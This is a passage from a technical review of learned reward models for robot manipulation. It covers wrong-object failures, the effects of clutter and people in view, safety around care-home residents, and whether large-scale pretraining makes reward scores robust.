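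The researchers scored the same videos again with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to about 0.01, so the model does respond to the kind of action the instruction describes. With "open the top drawer", it wrongly scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

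The training data are a likely reason. Liang and colleagues describe training Robometer to reject mismatches using pairs of videos with different instructions, drawn from across its collection. If one video shows a robot folding a towel in another room, the model can reject it without comparing any drawers. Lee and colleagues created many of RoboReward's failure examples artificially from successful demonstrations, which evidently didn't teach it to distinguish the drawers either. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

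### Which failures grow during training

It may seem odd that training increased a failure that Robometer scored slightly below success. The explanation comes from a standard model of reinforcement learning in which a policy seeks reward but pays a price for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let p₀(c) be the share of attempts with outcome c before training, p(c) the share afterwards and R(c) the score. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. Training then maximises

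Σ p(c) R(c) − β Σ p(c) ln[p(c) / p₀(c)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old, and β is the price of moving. Because the shares must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to p(c) has to be the same constant for every outcome:

R(c) − β ln[p(c) / p₀(c)] − β = constant.

Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = p₀(c) · e^(R(c)/β) / Z,

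where Z scales the shares so that they add up to 1. Lowering β means stronger optimisation. If R̄ is the current average score, the derivative of ln p(c) with respect to 1/β is R(c) − R̄. An outcome therefore becomes more common as long as it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with. It does not have to score higher than success.

In an invented example, a robot is supposed to put a blue cup on a tray while a green cup stands nearby. At first it succeeds in 20% of attempts, puts the green cup on the tray in 15%, and gets neither cup there in 65%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.65, 0.60 and 0.15.

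| β | Blue cup on tray | Green cup on tray | No cup on tray | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 23.6% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 67.7% | 30.8% | 1.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 78.4% | 21.6% | under 0.1% | 0.64 |

Success more than triples by the third row, but the robot also delivers the wrong cup twice as often as at the start. Both outcomes become more common as fewer attempts achieve nothing. The robot starts to deliver the green cup less often only after such attempts have nearly disappeared and the average has risen above 0.60.

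If the green cup scored 0.70 instead, success would rise from 20% to 33% and then 44% before falling back to 33% at β = 0.05. Engineers usually take falling success as a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward, but here success falls only when the green cup is already on the tray in two attempts out of three.

In the drawer experiments, the outcomes changed much as the formula predicts. Luo and colleagues trained a second starting policy with Robometer and compared attempts with the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The formula only approximates real training, because it reweights behaviour that the policy already shows, whereas training can also produce new behaviour. For the first starting policy, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures,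 and the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points.

### Predicting the effect with stacked cubes

Luo and colleagues also tested the rule on a task where its result is less obvious. A robot arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes, rather than with the average of all attempts.

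Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the near-red decoy stood there, stacking it scored 0.67 on average, while stacking the target scored 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. A third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, also ended with none, as predicted. A kitchen robot could similarly learn to fetch the wrong cup because of which side of the tray it stands on.

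The rule can serve as a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels each outcome, scores the videos and sees whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The check was correct in all nine main studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, which a person can label from video. However, it can't reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces or that nobody thought to label.

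### Putting the other objects back

To remove the false credit, Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, left the robot and the named object where they were, and rendered the frames again. If the robot had stacked the decoy, the new image showed the decoy back in its original place and nothing on the block. The average score for these attempts fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while the average for correct stacks stayed at 0.55.

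Training with these scores raised success on the stacking task from 19% to 82% and eliminated wrong-object stacks. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset.

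Two simpler remedies failed. The first subtracted the score a video gets when the instruction names the wrong drawer. Because Robometer barely distinguishes the drawers, the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second gave no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than that, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

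Re-rendering is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. In a home, software would have to recognise each object, record where it stood at the start and produce a realistic image of the room with the unnamed objects back in place. To remove the green cup from the tray, it would have to fill in the part of the tray hidden behind the cup. An image-editing model could do this, but it might also alter the blue cup, and the study didn't test edited photographs. The alternative is to train in a simulated copy of the room and then transfer the policy, as the researchers did with their cabinet, but a kitchen whose contents change every day is much harder to copy than a cabinet.

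The method also assumes that unnamed objects don't matter. If the robot has to push a bowl aside to make room for the cup, resetting the bowl in the picture makes it overlap with the cup. The reset would also put back anything a person had moved during the attempt.

### Rewards based on tracked objects

Another way to handle clutter is to calculate the reward only from the objects that matter. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, FLORA. A person or a detection program marks the gripper, the object and the target once in a reference picture. At the start of each attempt, an image-matching network finds the same regions in the new scene. A tracker then follows points on them in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects instead of the camera.

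A short program calculates a progress score from these positions, without using the colour of the tray. A language model writes the program from five demonstrations, and a numerical search tunes its thresholds and weights. For the cup, the program might first raise the score as the gripper approaches the cup, and then as the cup approaches the tray.

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on objects that looked different from those in the demonstrations. They learned a reward from one hinged box, then used it unchanged to train a real arm on two other boxes with different colours, textures and sizes. After 30 minutes of training, the arm opened one box in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 17 of 20. With a version of ReWiND as the reward, the arm failed every time, although ReWiND had worked on the original box. FLORA's advantage was smaller in simulation. When the colour and size of the objects changed,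 the correlation between FLORA's ranking of attempts and the correct ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.53, while ReWiND's fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

These tests don't show how well FLORA works in clutter. In the simulated tests, the gripper and objects always stayed in view. The researchers acknowledge that the reward may get worse when something hides an object, but they didn't measure by how much.

The design suggests that if the matching step picks the green cup instead of the blue one in the first image, every later calculation would refer to the green cup, and putting it on the tray would count as full progress. Tracking therefore leaves the wrong-object problem unsolved but moves much of it to a single image, which a person or a second program could check before the robot starts.

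A tracker can also jump to the wrong point during an attempt. FLORA rewards changes in progress and adds a bonus each time progress passes a new milestone. Suppose the milestones are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each worth 0.5. At a progress score of 0.3, the cup passes behind a box and the tracker jumps to a point on the tray, which raises the score to 0.9. When the cup reappears, the score returns to 0.3. Without discounting, the rewards for the 0.6 rise and fall cancel out. But the false rise passed two new milestones, and FLORA never withdraws milestone bonuses, so the robot keeps an extra 1.0 until the attempt ends.

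Xu and colleagues prove that these additions, like the shaping of VIP's scores, don't change which policy is best under the underlying reward. Here the underlying reward is a separate signal for whether the task succeeded, so if that signal counts the green cup as correct, the best policy will also treat it as correct.

### Objects the model has hardly seen

FLORA's unfamiliar boxes opened in the same way as the original, but assistive objects often differ in more than appearance. A spoon for someone with a weak grip may have a bent neck and a handle as thick as a broomstick. A reward model that doesn't recognise it as a spoon will give low scores to a robot that correctly puts it on the tray. The problem is worse if there is an ordinary spoon in the same drawer. Suppose the model scores delivery of the adapted spoon at 0.30 and of the ordinary one at 0.60, and the starting shares and the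 score for other failures are the same as in the cup example. At β = 0.1, success falls from 20% to 6%, and the robot brings the ordinary spoon in 90% of attempts.

With a pill organiser, it is hard to see whether the task is done. A weekly organiser 20 centimetres wide has seven lids, each just under 3 centimetres across. In the camera from the earlier example, which has a focal length of 300 pixels, a lid 1.2 metres away is about 7 pixels wide. A lid that hasn't clicked shut and stands 3 millimetres open differs from a closed one by less than a pixel. The lids also look alike and differ mainly in position, like the drawers that Robometer confused. A robot that opens Wednesday's compartment instead of Tuesday's could therefore receive nearly full reward.

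A walking frame is mostly thin tubes with gaps between them, so much of the area it covers in an image is background. The instruction "Bring the walking frame" also normally implies that the frame should stand unfolded, facing the right way and within reach. A reward model trained mainly on cups and drawers may give a high score to a folded frame leaning against the bed.

These examples are based on reasoning, not measurements. Luo and colleagues used drawers and cubes, and Xu and colleagues used pegs, light bulbs and hinged boxes in their real-robot tests. Neither study included an assistive device, so neither measured how large such errors would be.

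Results on ordinary objects suggest that results on unusual ones would vary widely from one object to the next. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in scenes outside its training data, its F1 score was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel.

*LIBERO-VPro* found that robot policies handled deformed objects better than objects in unusual poses. The policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 87% of attempts with tapered, twisted or otherwise deformed objects, but in only 30% when objects started in an unusual pose, such as a bowl lying upside down. If reward models behave similarly, the thick handle of an adapted spoon may cause fewer errors than a folded walking frame.

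Cluttered training scenes helped a policy, as the varied recordings in DROID did. Rasouli and colleagues trained π₀ on a real arm with 42 uncluttered examples of each skill, then added 45 cluttered ones. Success in cluttered test scenes rose from 47% to 65%, but failed grasps fell only from 29% to 23%. The added clutter came from a fixed set of object types, so the gain may be smaller for a device that appears in none of the examples.

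## People in view

Unlike an object left in front of the camera, people move around, pick things up and are often the reason for the task. A carer or resident can change a reward model's score by blocking the camera's view, moving the objects involved, doing part of the robot's task, or looking unlike anyone in the training videos. Public robot footage mostly leaves people out, so training on it does little to prepare a model for these situations.

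### Blocked views and moved objects

Suppose a carer leans over the table to cut up a resident's food just as the robot sets a cup on the tray, and her back hides the tray for ten seconds. When she straightens up, the cup may be on the tray, or she may have moved it aside. A reward model that uses the whole video can compare the images from before and after, but one that has to score the robot while she is in the way has no evidence about the cup.

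In their survey, Liang and colleagues measured how much a poor view worsens models' judgements of progress. They labelled whether each of several cameras filming a robot's attempt showed enough to judge the task, then tested whether models could tell rising from falling progress at the same moments in good and poor views. Robometer's Macro-F1 fell from 0.58 in good views to 0.53 in poor ones. The score of RynnValue-4B, which estimates the seconds left until completion, fell from 0.57 to 0.45. None of the 27 models in the study had a way to report that the evidence was missing. The test compared cameras, so it did not include the movement a carer's back adds to the image, which a model could mistake for progress.

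A carer can also move something the robot needs, such as by sliding the tray along to make room for a plate. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a reward model that compares images from before and after a movement, describes a trial of this kind. An operator moved the target slot while a trained arm was about to insert a part. The arm missed and the progress score dropped sharply, then rose again as the arm realigned and finished. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes a very similar trial, probably from the same experiment, so it is safer to count the two as one demonstration.

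A progress score doesn't always have to fall when an object moves. In *PALM* (2026), researchers moved a grape twice while a robot tried to pick it up, and the policy's own progress estimate stayed steady. This is reasonable if the robot has not yet picked up the grape, because it still has the same step to complete. In the slot trial, however, the move left the arm misaligned with its target.

In training, the robot loses reward because of what the carer did. If the reward is the change in score, moving the tray might reduce the robot's total by 0.3, which it regains by following the tray unless the attempt ends first. Random losses mainly make training noisier, but losses that depend on the robot's behaviour can change that behaviour. If carers tend to move the tray whenever the robot works beside them, the robot can get more reward by waiting until they have left, even if the resident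 is thirsty now.

### Credit for a person's work

Suppose a robot is told to bring a cup to a resident. The robot carries the cup to the middle of the table and stops, and the resident leans across and picks it up. The last image shows the resident holding the cup, so a success score near 1 describes the task state correctly. But that score is too high as a reward for the robot, because the resident did half the work.

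The error is harmless if the robot uses the score only to decide when to stop, because the task is already done. In training, though, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour from it. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60% of attempts when it carries the cup all the way, because it sometimes spills the drink. When it stops halfway, the residents who take part in the training reach the cup themselves in 80% of attempts. A reward for the final state averages 0.6 for full delivery and 0.8 for stopping halfway, so training favours stopping halfway. A resident with limited reach would get no drink from this robot and could fall while reaching for the cup.

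Some reward models, including VIP and LIV, are designed to learn from human actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes two other methods. DVD uses human videos and a small amount of robot data to learn whether two videos show the same task, then uses that similarity as a reward. XIRL learns a representation from demonstrations by different bodies and rewards a robot for getting closer to the goal in that representation. Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards lists transfer from people to robots among the abilities that benchmarks evaluate.

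A model with this ability scores an action similarly whether a hand or a gripper performs it, which is useful if the robot later works alone. When a person and a robot are both in view, the model also has to identify which of them acted, and its training may never have required that. This concern is inferred from how the models learn, not from a measured error rate.

One remedy is to pay the robot only for progress that it causes. Let Φ be the progress score, and let c_t be 1 if the robot moves the object at step t and 0 otherwise. The robot's total reward is then

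R = Σ_t c_t · [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)].

If the robot raises progress from 0 to 0.5 and the resident raises it from 0.5 to 1, the robot earns 0.5. This rule is harder to apply to a handover, because both hold the cup for a moment and the purpose of the task is for the resident to take it. An engineer has to decide in advance how to count those steps.

The rule also needs a reliable value for c_t. *MERGE* (Deigmoeller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models on a related problem. Its 16 recordings show one or two people, sometimes with a robot, sorting fruit, pouring drinks and handing things over. For each event, a model had to identify the action, the object, the object's position relative to other things and whether the robot was interacting with the person, within five seconds of the correct time. On an F1 scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.24, GPT-4o 0.23 and Gemini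 2.5 Flash 0.10. Gemini scored 0.16 when it received the images as video.

The scores rose to between 0.35 and 0.42 when the models received cropped pictures of each object and a signal from software that tracked people's actions. The measure is strict, because one wrong detail makes the whole event count as wrong. GPT-5 scored 0.56 on the robot's involvement alone. Newer models may do better, and none of these models was producing a reward. Still, the results suggest that a developer should test separately whether a model recognises who finished a task, instead of assuming it does because it recognises that the task is finished.

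### Policies around active people

The largest tests of robots around people evaluate policies. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has 37 simulated tasks in which an animated person acts while the robot works. In seven cueing tasks, the person's behaviour shows what the robot should do, as when the person offers it an object. In ten contribution tasks, the person completes part of the job. In ten interruption tasks, the person temporarily holds or inspects something the robot needs. In the other ten, called co-presence tasks, the person does unrelated work nearby.

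Four policies learned from 300 demonstrations per task, and the researchers tested each on 100 new episodes per task. An episode counted as a success only if the robot finished without touching the person. The table also includes two scripted programs that receive the objects' exact positions. One of them also receives information about what the person is doing. All figures are percentages of episodes.

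| Policy or program | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 16 | 16 | 9 | 31 | 19 | 20.7 |
| ACT | 11 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Diffusion Policy | 17 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 17.4 |
| SmolVLA | 11 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 21.4 |
| Program without information about the person | 38 | 54 | 0 | 97 | 48 | 29.9 |
| Program with information about the person | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 0.0 |

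The two programs have the same movement skills, so the difference in their results comes from the information they have about the person. That information hardly matters when the person works separately, but it determines the outcome of every interruption task. A reward model needs it too, because without it the model can't distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that is correctly waiting while someone looks at the cup they have picked up.

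Much of the learned policies' low success is due to clumsiness. Zhou and colleagues attribute 60% to 66% of failures to manipulation or to recovery after the person changed something, and 22% to 27% to collisions. A separate experiment shows the effect of the person more clearly. ACT, trained on tasks without people, succeeded in 42% of episodes when alone and 10% when a person contributed, interrupted or worked nearby. Training on matching scenes with people raised success with a person present to 15%.

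ACT was also tested on a real arm that had to empty a bin, with 30 trials per condition. After training in simulation without people, the arm succeeded in 40% of trials when it worked alone, 13% when a person did part of the task and none when a person interrupted. Training with simulated people raised success to 33% when a person did part of the task but did not improve it when a person interrupted.

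### Unfamiliar clothing, bodies and equipment

A resident in a reclining wheelchair, with a blanket over her knees and an oxygen tube, may look unlike anyone in a model's training videos, as may a carer in gloves and a plastic apron. If the robot hands the resident a cup correctly and the score is lower than it would be for a standing adult, the cause is an appearance shift. But posture and equipment can also change the correct score. A cup half a metre away may be within reach for someone sitting up but not for someone lying down. A good model's score would depend on the resident's reach but not on the colour of her blanket.

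In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in people's appearance affect policies. Their dataset contains 10,563 recordings (164 hours) of a two-armed robot, each with a person in the workspace. The 60 tasks are divided equally among working together, working side by side and following a person's directions. For the tests, they fine-tuned the policy π₀.₅ on six of the tasks and ran each task 20 times per condition.

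The robot succeeded in 75.8% of trials with the familiar operator in familiar clothing. Success fell to 65.0% when the operator wore colours absent from the training data, and to 64.2% when two new people with different builds replaced the operator. With 120 trials per condition, the margin of error on each drop is about 11 points, roughly the size of the drop itself, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to around 20 points.

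Most of the added failures were manipulation errors, such as missed grasps. The robot mostly kept yielding to people and coordinating with them, but it misread pointing gestures more often when an unfamiliar person made them. A new person differs in both movement and build, so the test can't show which difference caused the misreadings.

A new background had little effect. When Song and colleagues surrounded the table with a nature scene, the success rate for sorting waste stayed at 65%, and the rate for storing food fell from 70% to 65%, a difference of one trial. They also had two people sort waste beside a robot that had learned with only one person. The success rate was again 65%. Someone's arm entered the robot's workspace 46 times while it was acting, and the robot avoided a collision 44 times. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which is common at a shared dining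 table.

HABIT and HARP-Bench both test policies, so they give only indirect evidence of how much a reward model's score might change, as did the earlier policy tests of lighting and clutter. A reward model doesn't have to grasp objects, so a new apron could affect it less than it affected these policies. But HABIT's policies were trained on recordings that all included a person, an advantage that a reward model trained on DROID or similar footage lacks.

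### Progress that endangers someone

A reward model can recognise every person and object correctly and still reward dangerous behaviour, because progress on the task is only part of what matters. Suppose a robot can move a cup to a tray in 30 steps, or in 20 by passing a few centimetres from the resident's face. With a reward of 1 for placing the cup on the tray and a discount factor of 0.99, the long route is worth 0.74 and the short one 0.82, so training favours the short route.

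A robot also loses reward when it gives way. HABIT's operators pulled the arms back whenever a collision seemed likely. A robot that does this while carrying a cup to a tray moves away from the tray, so its progress score falls and it finishes later than a robot that keeps going.

In HARP-Bench, π₀ had the most successes of any policy, almost twice as many as ACT, but it also hit the person twice as often as ACT did. Its closest approach to the person averaged 9.5 centimetres per episode, compared with 13.3 for ACT. A reward model that checks only the objects would not detect these collisions.

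*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested whether policies stop for hazards, including a hand or a person. Four policies, among them π₀ and π₀.₅, kept moving in every scene. After safety training, another policy's rate of unsafe action fell from 98.9% to 9.7%, and to 0.5% in scenes with a hand. The study's strict criterion counted any predicted movement above a small threshold as unsafe, whatever its direction.

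However, standing still can be unsafe. In an early version of HABIT's waste-sorting task, operators stopped the arms when a person approached, and the resulting policy often collided with people. It learned to avoid them after the operators began pulling the arms back instead. A reward for standing still would have encouraged the earlier behaviour.

### Reward models compared with human judges

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined whether reward models penalise the faults that people notice. They used recordings from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites give the same instruction to different policies without knowing which is which. An evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and explains which of two attempts was better. Tian and colleagues compared these judgments with the outputs of three reward models: ReWiND, GVL using GPT-5, and the model from *Robo-Dopamine*.

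For each task c, let P_c be the set of pairs of attempts to which the evaluator gave different scores, and D_c the share of those pairs that the reward model put in the opposite order. The accuracy over all tasks is

A = 1 − Σ_c |P_c| · D_c / Σ_c |P_c|.

If a model gets one of six pairs wrong on one task and two of three wrong on another, its overall accuracy is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

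The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.60s for pouring and turning objects, and between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools. Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts by adding up each model's rewards over all steps. A longer video can get a higher total just because it has more steps, so the summing may account for some of the disagreement.

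Individual videos show the problem more directly. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, nuts spilled beside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. A model can therefore miss a visible fault, even when the instruction explicitly forbids it, as with the bowl. These examples involve damage and mess rather than injury, so they don't show how the models would score a robot that struck a person.

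Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data, and they tested this by giving GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For the hardest tasks, the model also needed scores showing when each failed attempt went wrong. To get these, they had GVL score pairs of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. With these scored examples, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

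The experiment supports their explanation for GVL, which received the extra examples without retraining. It doesn't show how much models that already train on failures would gain from more failure data. RoboReward's training data include attempts from RoboArena, and Robometer's include failed and clumsy attempts, but neither model was in the comparison.

Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that more video won't help because cameras can't capture force or touch. They reply that the human judges saw the faults without such signals. Another is that a model could estimate its own uncertainty instead of learning from failures. They answer that a developer with only good examples can hardly measure how often the model wrongly approves bad ones. A third is that explicit rules, such as a minimum distance from a person, could replace learned scores. They accept that rules are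 easier to check but doubt that rules can cover everything that happens in an open environment, and they expect the two approaches to complement each other.

### Bad examples near frail people

Nobody can ethically let a robot hit care-home residents to collect examples for a reward model. Tian and colleagues mainly ask developers to stop discarding recordings of failures that already occur in testing and normal use. In a care facility, even these recordings would show residents at vulnerable moments, and some residents with dementia could not give informed consent to having the recordings released.

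HABIT shows how much protection such recording needs even with healthy adults. The people in its videos were employees who had given written consent and received safety briefings, and an emergency stop was always within reach. The researchers blurred all faces before release. The operators pulled the robot arms back whenever a collision threatened, so the demonstrations are good for training a policy but contain little of the behaviour that a reward model should learn to score low.

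Healthy volunteers can pose for some of the missing pictures, but the labels for those pictures won't always be right for residents. A robot arm that brushes an employee's shoulder may deserve a small penalty, but the same contact could knock over a resident standing with a walking frame. The label depends on the person as well as the movement, so people who know the residents would have to help set it.

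Simulation avoids the physical risk. π₀ alone collided with the animated person in about 770 of its 3,700 HARP-Bench episodes, and the simulator can identify each collision from the geometry. A developer could use episodes like these as low-scoring examples. But the animations come from motion-capture libraries that include performances by professional actors, and scripted events control their timing. The animations don't capture how a frail person loses balance or fails to get out of the way. Tian and colleagues recommend using simulated failures to supplement real ones.

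### Comparisons still to be made

Neither HABIT nor HARP-Bench scores the same robot footage with and without a person, and neither do Tian and colleagues. Liang and colleagues survey what 13 reward-model benchmarks measure, including their own, and do not list people in view. These works therefore don't show how much a bystander alone would change the score from a model such as Robometer.

HARP-Bench already has most of the tools for such a test. It measured rendering speed in scenes with no person, a motionless person and a moving person. A tester could replay one robot attempt in all three versions and compare the scores. The correct progress score is the same in each, as long as the person touches nothing and stays out of the robot's way. The test should include failed attempts, because a person standing beside an empty tray might make an unfinished delivery look complete.

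Reward models need a separate test for differences between groups of people. Suppose a correct handover of a cup scores 0.80 for a standing adult and 0.55 for a wheelchair user. A robot that stops when the score reaches 0.60 would keep pushing the cup towards the wheelchair user after she had taken it. An average over all recipients could hide this error if few of them used wheelchairs.

HABIT compared three people, who weighed 57, 77 and 120 kilograms. It did not compare people by age, skin tone, wheelchair use, or whether they were lying down or sitting up. When Song and colleagues retrained π₀.₅ on videos with blurred faces, success on each task changed by at most one trial in 20. This suggests the policy hardly relied on faces, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone, because hands and forearms remained visible. The experiment also doesn't show whether the vision models inside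 reward models respond differently to these groups.

A test needs roughly 280 trials per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 76% to 65%. These trials should involve many different people, just as a test of new homes needs many homes.

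## Whether large-scale pretraining makes the scores robust

Developers cannot film every kitchen, so many hope that a large and varied training set will teach a reward model to ignore irrelevant details such as lighting. If the videos show cups on trays under many different lamps, the lighting carries no information about the cup, and the model should learn to rely on the cup itself.

This works for some misleading cues but not for others. Suppose K laboratories each contribute the same number of recordings, and c_k is the correlation in laboratory k between an irrelevant cue and the correct score. If the cue and the score vary equally widely everywhere, the correlation within the pooled data is the average

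c = (1/K) · Σ_k c_k.

If the correlations c_k from K laboratories scatter around a mean m with standard deviation σ, c typically lies within about σ/√K of m. Brightness may rise towards the end of a task in one laboratory and fall in another, so m is 0. With σ = 0.5, a single laboratory typically gives a misleading correlation of about 0.5 in either direction, while 100 laboratories give about 0.05. But later frames show more progress in every collection of successful demonstrations, so if m is 0.9 for elapsed time, c stays near 0.9 however many laboratories contribute. Only recordings in which time passes without progress, such as failed attempts, can weaken that correlation.

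The claim that pretraining makes scores robust can mean three separate things: that general training on images and text helps, that more robot video helps, or that a larger model helps. A developer who replaces a small network with a large vision-language model (VLM) trained on a million robot videos changes all three factors at once, and usually the labels too.

### General image and text pretraining

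An early test of this idea was discouraging. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 pretrained vision models as sources of image features for robot policies. Features from networks designed for robot control, many of them trained on videos of people handling objects, often failed after small changes in lighting or surface texture, or when distractors appeared. Many researchers had expected these features to be the best. Among vision transformers, a common type of network, the best predictor of success under such changes was how well the network's attention separated objects from their background, although nobody had trained it to do that.

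The study concerned policies, but reward models that measure the distance to a goal picture use the same kind of features.

Most newer reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM). Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. To test how much this contributes, the Robometer paper compares the model with a 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND's network trained on the same robot recordings. In unfamiliar scenes, the ReWiND version's Kendall's τ_a for ranking attempts was 0.01, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

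Neither robot recordings alone nor a VLM alone were therefore enough to make the scores robust. In the same scenes, TOPReward, which queries Qwen3-VL without further training, reached 0.13, and GVL with GPT-5 mini reached 0.19.

However, ReWiND's network differs from the pretrained VLM in more than its pretraining. It has an eighth as many parameters, and its image encoder, DINOv2, is also pretrained. The comparison shows that a pretrained VLM is a much better starting point than ReWiND's network, but not whether the advantage comes from language, finer visual detail or size.

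General pretraining can also limit how robust the scores are. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues left Qwen3-VL's image encoder unchanged and trained only the parts that combine the image with the text and produce the answer. If the encoder loses the edge between a white cup and a white tray in bright light, this training cannot restore it.

### More robot video

The clearest evidence that pretraining on robot video helps comes from a comparison of two models with the same backbone. Liang and colleagues took Robometer and Qwen3-VL, the base model it was built from, and trained both further on RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 recordings of successes and failures from 53 real and simulated scenes. Robometer's τ_a rose from 0.44 to 0.80, while Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10. Pretraining on robot video therefore made the model easier to adapt, although a single household could not supply 11,000 recordings.

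More video can also make a model worse if it contains the wrong mixture of outcomes. Nearly all the public demonstrations that Lee and colleagues used were successful, so they created examples of failure by changing only the instruction or by cutting the video short before the robot had finished. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has only partly succeeded if the new instruction is to put it on a shelf, and has failed completely if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They also included RoboArena, whose recordings contain real failures graded by people. The table shows the mean absolute error of a 4-billion-parameter model, on grades from 1 to 5, after training on different mixtures.

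| Training data | All test sets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No robot training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

After training on the tens of thousands of robot videos in the second mixture, the model did worse overall than it did with no robot training. It probably learned a shortcut. Every demonstration was graded 5, and all the failures came from RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform. A model can fit such data by judging only footage that resembles RoboArena and giving everything else a 5. Testing on RoboArena alone would have hidden the problem, because the error there was the lowest of the four.

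The same thing could happen with footage from homes. If a developer collects successful demonstrations in residents' kitchens but failures only in the laboratory, the model may learn to associate a kitchen with success.

Liang and colleagues found a way to use failures that nobody has graded. Robometer's training loss has three parts:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

L_prog and L_succ train the progress and success scores. L_pref compares two recordings, A and B, made under the same instruction. If A is better, then

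L_pref = −ln p(A is better than B),

where p is the model's own estimate. A probability of 0.9 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. This avoids a difficult labelling problem. When a robot drops a cup halfway to the tray, it is hard to say whether each frame deserves 0.3 or 0.5, but easy to say that a successful delivery was better.

Their training collection, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. About 13% come from datasets that mix successes with failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. The next table gives τ_a for six sets of recordings from scenes that were not in the training data. The sets come from the University of Southern California (USC), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD). Each is labelled with the university's name followed by the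 robot's.

| Test set | RoboReward 4B | Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | Robometer, RBM-1M without failures | Robometer, all of RBM-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| USC Koch | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| USC Trossen | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| USC xArm | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| MIT Franka | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| UTD SO-101 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
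| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

RBM-1M contains RoboReward's 45,000 training examples and over 20 times as many others. Training Robometer on RBM-1M instead of RoboReward's data raised the average τ_a across six sets by 0.09, but τ_a fell on two of them. If the six sets are treated as independent, the margin of error on this gain is about 0.17, so the true benefit could be zero. Adding failures to RBM-1M improved τ_a on all six sets, by an average of 0.14 with a margin of error of about 0.04. Without failures, RBM-1M did no better than RoboReward's data, which include them.

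The effect of failures may be somewhat smaller than that. When the researchers left out only the comparisons between better and worse attempts at the same task, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Leaving out videos played partly backwards lowered it to 0.48, the largest drop from removing any one kind of comparison. Artificial and simulated failures helped on real robots, which is encouraging because nobody can stage real failures around frail residents.

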